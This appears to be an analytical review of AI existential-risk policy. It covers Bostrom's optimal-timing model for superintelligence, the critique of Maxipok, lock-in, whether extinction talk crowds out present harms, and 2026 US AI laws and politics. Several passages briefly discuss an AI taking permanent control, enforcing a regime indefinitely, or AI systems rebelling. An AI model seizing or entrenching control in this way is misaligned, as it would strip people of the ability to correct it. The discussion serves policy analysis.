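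Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one example, the chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. An industry should switch once its gain from switching that year is greater than the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the loss if it can't. Industries that could do the least damage should therefore switch first.

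Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that half the industries could not switch back to it, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption optimally takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

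These long delays partly reflect an assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new technology were twice as productive from the start and improved by 2.6% a year, then under the same formula a quarter of industries would switch immediately and the rest within about 23 years. With 3.8% annual improvement, full adoption would still take more than 50 years.

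Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the number of industries using the technology doesn't affect how soon a disaster would appear, so people always learn something by waiting. They accept that if early use taught people about the dangers, it could make sense to experiment in a few industries. They also measure damage as lost output, which suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction.

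Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. A simpler policy would bar industries where the technology could do the most harm from using it until the risk has fallen. This temporary side constraint would leave the rest of the economy free to adopt the technology.

### Extinction as the end of all options

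Option value is a reason to prevent extinction even for someone unsure whether the future will be good. Bostrom argued in 2013 that because people may be confused about what is ultimately valuable, they should preserve their ability to find out and act on it. Extinction would end any chance to correct mistaken views about, for example, how to treat animals or whether to settle space.

A pessimist might think there is a 40% chance that the long-term future is worth 100 and a 60% chance that it is full of misery and worth −100. Survival then has an expected value of −20, which is worse than extinction at 0. But if later generations would recognise a miserable future and end it, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −100, and the expected value of survival rises to 40.

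One objection is that survival has this value only if later people can choose well and will do so. If they would stop the misery with probability c, survival is worth 40 − 60 × (1 − c), which is positive only if c is above one-third. They may also be least likely to correct the worst futures, because a world full of misery probably has rulers who do not mind it or is controlled by nobody. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi point out that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and ignore it, or avoid ever hearing an argument that might change their mind.

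Survival still has option value under this objection, but that value depends on who will be in charge. Someone who wants to prevent extinction to keep options open should also want to protect free debate, elections and other means of correcting mistakes. They should also worry about an AI taking permanent control, even if it left everyone alive.

### Precautions that cannot be undone

Measures against a catastrophe can also close off options. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could go wrong. Two would be especially hard to reverse. The system for enforcing the pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule, and a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban.

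A pause could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. Each time the pause was due to end, officials might prefer a little more safety work. Officials healthy enough to wait for decades might also hand over to successors who felt the same way. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, so he is more concerned about a pause under a single dominant power or a world body.

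In the example of the new technology, waiting is worth 6.3 if the ban ends on time and nothing if it never ends, so waiting is better than deploying at once unless the chance of a permanent ban is above 84%. A permanent dictatorship is a more serious danger. If it would be as bad as the harmful technology, with a loss of 20, a chance of just over 20% would make deploying at once the better choice.

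How easily a pause can end depends on who imposes it. If a leading company delays a launch to do more safety work, then once its rivals catch up it has to stop waiting or persuade them to wait too. This makes its pause hard to abuse but probably short, since the leaders are only a few months apart. A national moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the armed forces and so push AI towards military uses. An international ban with good inspections could avoid that exemption, but if the ban outlived its purpose, development could not continue in any country.

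MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them. Governments could apply the same rule to emergency powers, which would help prevent the powers from continuing through inertia. The rule would not help against a leader who used the powers to take control of the body that votes on renewal.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Waiting costs only one point in the example above, but with advanced AI it could cost many lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, compares the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. People should go on using AI as long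 as

risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. With these figures, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. As people get richer this value rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

The speed of that rise depends on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk were 2% a year, they should never start in either case.

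Jones also considers a single risk at the moment of launch. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting, compared with a future of 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
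| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk: halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and after discounting, that improvement alone justifies a 25% chance of extinction.

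Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. If AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting the future becomes about 11 times as valuable. In another example, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

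All these figures compare AI now with no AI ever, which leaves out option value. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered. A 20% risk might be worth taking if the alternative were to give up longer lives permanently, but not if five years of research would cut it to 5%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include such pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was best in some cases.

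### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and not to Russian roulette. On average, people have about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x that it kills everyone, would raise life expectancy if

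(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% also depends on giving a year of life in the distant future as much weight as one next year. With a 3% discount rate, the limit for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, falls to 44%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays, without discounting:

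| Risk if launched today | Research removes 10% of the remaining risk per year | 50% per year | 90% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, 2.5% of people die during a year's wait. If the launch carries a 20% risk, a fifth of them would have died in it anyway, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. If research removes a tenth of the risk per year, the safer launch saves about 2% of people. The deaths and the lives saved nearly balance, so only a short wait is worthwhile.

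But the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. An annual death rate of 2.5% matches an average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the coming year. The real rate is about 0.75%, because most people are not yet old. With that rate, the best delay in this case rises from eight months to roughly a decade. If research removed 90% of the risk per year, the best delay would still be under two years.

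In later versions of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

He also adds safety tests, so that developers can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios if developers act on what they learn.

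### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a bungled attempt to slow AI down could do harm. But in the models where decision-makers can speed up development as well as delay the launch, speeding it up is often the better choice.

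Averaging life expectancy across everyone also leads to a conclusion that few people would accept. A treatment certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Bostrom reduces the problem by giving less weight to extra years in an already long life. With that change and a 3% discount rate, the best choice in his model is never to launch an AI with an 80% risk if safety research makes no progress, but to launch at once if the risk is 50%.

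Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and a total of their own years of life does not include that wish. Bostrom does not argue that only living people matter morally, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Waiting would also do much less harm if ordinary medical research slowed ageing. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, which might make it sensible to wait 50 years before launching. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

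The calculation does show that an argument based on the interests of living people has limits. They have an interest in surviving AI, but also in the cures it might bring. Those interests can justify a large safety budget and a pause of several years, but they can justify a permanent ban only if the risk is very high and likely to stay high, or if AI would do little to lengthen lives.

### The case against Maxipok

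Bostrom's claim that existential risk should come first led him to propose Maxipok, a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, even for people who care mostly about the far future.

They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe without the action, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. With the action, these become P and K. The action then adds

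(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

A policy's existential impact is the value of making a catastrophe less likely. Its trajectory impact is the value of changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

In their example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but lowers the value of the future from 100 to 95. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government makes things worse by 4, yet under Maxipok we should choose it. If it instead removed a 10% risk of extinction, its existential impact would be 10, which would outweigh the loss of 5 and make it worth having.

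Maxipok would be a good rule if trajectory impacts were always negligible. This would be the case if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing this.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually become an excellent one. People with enormous wealth would soon satisfy their own needs, so even a weak wish to do good might determine how they spend the rest. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some people might have selfish desires that keep using up wealth, such as wanting to live for as long as possible. People may also be sincerely wrong about what is good, and spend their wealth on building ever more temples to their god.

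Another argument for Maxipok is that value might have a fairly low ceiling. A world of 100 billion happy, free people may already seem close to the best possible future, so most futures without a catastrophe would be close to the ceiling. But if the ceiling were too low, the world might have nearly reached it already, leaving little reason to care about the far future. And if there is no matching limit on how bad things can get, even a minuscule chance of vast suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would not support Maxipok.

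Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses. A future that missed it would then be almost worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them, which suggests that extremes of experience may be limited. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. They add that different groups might control different shares of the future's resources, in which case the future's value would depend on the share held by people who pursued the best use. If they controlled 30%, the future would have about 30% of the greatest possible value.

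This last point is their strongest argument, because it applies even if the best use of resources is far better than the rest. They also argue that someone unsure which theory is right should expect a range of possible values. They recognise that this argument is less decisive, since a theory with much higher stakes could still dominate the average.

### Whether lock-in could happen this century

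Trajectory changes can matter as much as preventing extinction only if they last. In the world-government example, the government makes the future 5% worse at every later time. If it fell after a thousand years and left no trace, the loss would be tiny compared with the value of a future lasting millions of years. With a 1% extinction risk, the world government is a mistake only if the damage affects more than a fifth of the future's total value.

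MacAskill and Assadi therefore rely on lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. They describe two ways in which it could happen:

- AI could enforce a constitution or a dictator's orders indefinitely. It could keep copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so that its goals did not drift.
- Groups could divide up space and then hold what they had taken. The distance between stars might make a settled system much easier to defend than to attack.

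Temporary power might lead to permanent power. A dictator who held on for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and by then might have an AI able to make the regime permanent.

*Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, which published the paper, says lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This claim is modest by itself, because someone who shared the 2023 sceptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI could accept it by thinking lock-in about as likely. MacAskill and Assadi call lock-in reasonably likely but give no probability.

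No government has ever been permanent. Dictators die, their soldiers and officials change sides, and foreign rivals defeat them. AI could remove some of these weaknesses, especially if it replaced soldiers and officials and one power controlled the world. But a permanent regime would also have to survive technical failures, rebellions by its own AI systems and unforeseen disasters. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse per century would last 10,000 years on average. To last a million years on average, it would need to reduce that chance to 0.01%. Thorstad questioned whether existential risk could ever fall that low, and there is similar reason to doubt that a regime's risk of collapse could. The possibility is serious enough to plan for, but the evidence does not support a confident estimate.

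Someone who rejects lock-in entirely cannot simply return to Maxipok. If everything except extinction fades with time, even a dictatorship designed to be permanent would eventually end, and the right aim would be for civilisation to survive in some form. MacAskill and Assadi note that an AI that replaced humanity would count as a continuation of the civilisation that humans began. On this view, preventing an AI takeover would not be a priority.

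They want altruists to prevent harmful lock-in, postpone it, or improve what gets locked in. They suggest spreading control of advanced AI among several countries and companies, carefully settling the rights of digital minds, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They do not estimate what any of this would cost or how likely it is to work. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, making the future 1% better is worth 90% as much as cutting the risk by one percentage point. The better use of money therefore depends mainly on which is cheaper to achieve.

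## Whether concern about one risk crowds out others

Even a small budget for preventing an AI catastrophe could do harm if talk of extinction took attention away from other problems. Critics say this is already happening in AI policy. They argue that governments neglect AI that already watches people, discriminates against them, threatens their jobs and concentrates power in a few companies, while regulators, journalists and donors discuss whether AI might one day kill everyone.

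*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument that concern about one risk crowds out others. The four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, were responding to the 2023 statement that called extinction from AI a global priority. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that academics and funders can take on only so many problems. They add that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms also helps against extinction. For example, teaching people to resist scams run by AI would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate them.

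In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to the argument from future lives because it counts so many of them that they outweigh any violation of living people's rights. The objection is fair, but it has much less force against an argument based on the risk to people now alive.

Whether attention to extinction is a distraction depends partly on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely, while someone who puts the risk at 10% would say it deserves the attention. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. On both extinction and jobs, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and less in their values.

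Researchers can study whether concern about one risk displaces concern about others without determining how likely extinction is. Displacement could happen because the public has limited attention, because legislators have limited time, or because companies use distant dangers to avoid rules on present ones.

### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely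 various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group's:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
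| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear in the larger June study. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

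The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, so the ratings don't measure what they would give up. Most importantly, participants were not making decisions for an institution. A committee chair with ten hearings to schedule has to leave something out, even after becoming more worried about every item on the list. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

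Extinction risk has not dominated news coverage of AI either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that journalists around the world wrote most about societal risks, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that news coverage concentrates on tangible harms, and that it gives misinformation more prominence than academic papers do. Neither study can show what journalists would have covered if nobody had warned of extinction.

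Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

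### Legislators' time

There is no sign that concern about extinction is crowding out other subjects in the reports of the committees that American states have set up to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 committees that had published one. None discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, while bias and misinformation were common topics. The committees emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague. In these reports, hopes for economic gain are more likely than concern about extinction to be drawing attention away from present harms.

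The laws show a similar pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July. Fourteen covered companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a new safety law for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* reports that the largest group of state AI bills in 2025, about 20%, concerned governments' own use of AI. The number of laws is a rough measure of how legislatures spend their time, though, because one disputed bill can occupy a legislature for months.

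The critics' prediction looks strongest on discrimination. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protections against biased algorithms in 2026, with Colorado greatly narrowing its 2024 law. But he points to a different possible cause, President Trump's December 2025 order for a legal campaign against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. The order exempted child safety and data centres, the two areas where states then became especially active. New York's Senate still passed a broad discrimination bill with compulsory audits, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

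International meetings can cover fewer subjects than legislatures. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, leaving one for all of AI's possible effects on democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those subjects. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models.

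### Donors' money

The rapid growth in AI safety funding does not show that donors took the money from other AI causes. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

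To show that AI safety crowds out work on discrimination or surveillance, critics would need evidence that its donors would otherwise have paid for that work. At Coefficient Giving, spending on global health and farm animals seems more likely to lose out, and even its global health grants rose sharply in 2026. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter, finds that donors concerned about extreme risks unusually favour technical problems over social ones. Within AI safety, such donors may therefore neglect the laws and institutions that determine whether companies use safety research at all.

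### Whether distant risks suit the companies

Müller and Spielkamp suggest that AI companies like to talk about superintelligence because it does not threaten their business. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. A company can therefore appear responsible by funding research on distant dangers while resisting liability for the harm its products do now. Müller and Spielkamp also describe how donors gained influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

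The theory explains symbolic gestures better than legislation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, cite California's SB 1047 as a bill that critics accused of steering policy towards speculative threats. The bill would have required safety testing and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. In this case, fear of distant risks led to a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

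Companies and investors also have more direct ways to influence regulation. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Lobbying records showing that a company cited extinction risk to defeat a privacy or discrimination rule would be much better evidence for the theory than its executives talking about both issues.

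### Rules that serve both concerns

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that violations of rights could weaken democracy, leaving it unable to coordinate against a catastrophe. If they are right, protecting rights also reduces existential risk, although nobody has measured by how much.

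Incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers could help with almost any danger from AI, because they all tell outsiders what companies know. Several states have adopted them for the largest developers:

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
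| Illinois | January 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the audit date. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers but not the other duties.

These laws address present harms less than the list suggests. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hiring system that rejected thousands of qualified women would not meet that definition. The same reporting system would cover discrimination or fraud only if legislators extended it, and they would also have to require reports from smaller companies that merely use AI.

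The aims sometimes conflict, as Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about restricting AI to a few companies suggests. Richards and colleagues add that limits on releasing models openly could make AI less transparent. This conflict is hard to avoid, because releasing a model openly to critics and competitors means releasing it to everyone. Richards and colleagues also worry that scientists who have to answer questions about how their work affects extinction risk may spend less effort on whether it is reproducible or biased.

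### AI in the 2026 elections

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults for the AP-NORC Center. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

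Other worries about AI were widespread too. Fifty-three per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about its effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. In March, seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These polls show no sign that fear of losing control of AI crowds out concern about jobs or the environment.

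Yet a voter can call ten issues very important and vote on only one of them. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' leading concerns before the November midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. After the elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last on his list of what had decided people's votes, at 1%. The same voters named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

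In local ballots, where people could vote on AI directly, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Mills describes voters worried about electricity bills, water, surveillance and buildings where hardly anyone works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, thought people were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. The political force behind AI regulation therefore comes largely from present concerns, and people who fear extinction may need the support of these voters more than the voters need theirs.

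Concern about extinction has nevertheless reached Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026).

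### Emergency politics

A threat that seems to outrank everything else can also become a reason to suspend ordinary limits on power. The resulting powers can do great harm even if they are temporary.

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order that let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast, and the government held them in camps without charge. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. Government lawyers had not told the Court about a naval intelligence report that undermined the army's case. In 1983 a commission created by Congress concluded, in *Personal Justice Denied*, that military necessity had not justified the policy.

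Japan posed a real danger to the United States during World War II, but the government never showed that the mass detention of people of Japanese descent reduced it. In Hawaii, which Japan had bombed, people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population, and the authorities detained only about 1% of them. Hawaii was under martial law, so its policies were not a good example of restraint, but they show that mass detention was unnecessary even by the standards of the time.

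Richards and colleagues fear similar reasoning about AI. If extinction is a serious possibility, they ask, why not outlaw the chips that AI runs on, or bomb data centres? They expect most researchers to reject such measures, and take this as a sign that few believe the risk is high. But some people accept them. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought reducing the danger justified some risk of nuclear war. He believed that building superintelligence under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so he considered milder measures reckless.

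Defenders of strict measures can also reply that a ban need not be an emergency power. Scher and colleagues want an international agreement with inspections, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would have to pass both houses of Congress and survive court challenges. Acting early may protect the ordinary limits on government power, since a government that waits for a disaster will probably act hastily and with the support of a frightened public.

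On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department hurriedly used existing export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, although the president's order on testing new models disclaims any licensing requirement. The withdrawal may have been justified, but outsiders can judge that only if they can see the evidence, and a high estimate of the overall risk does not show that a particular restriction reduces it.
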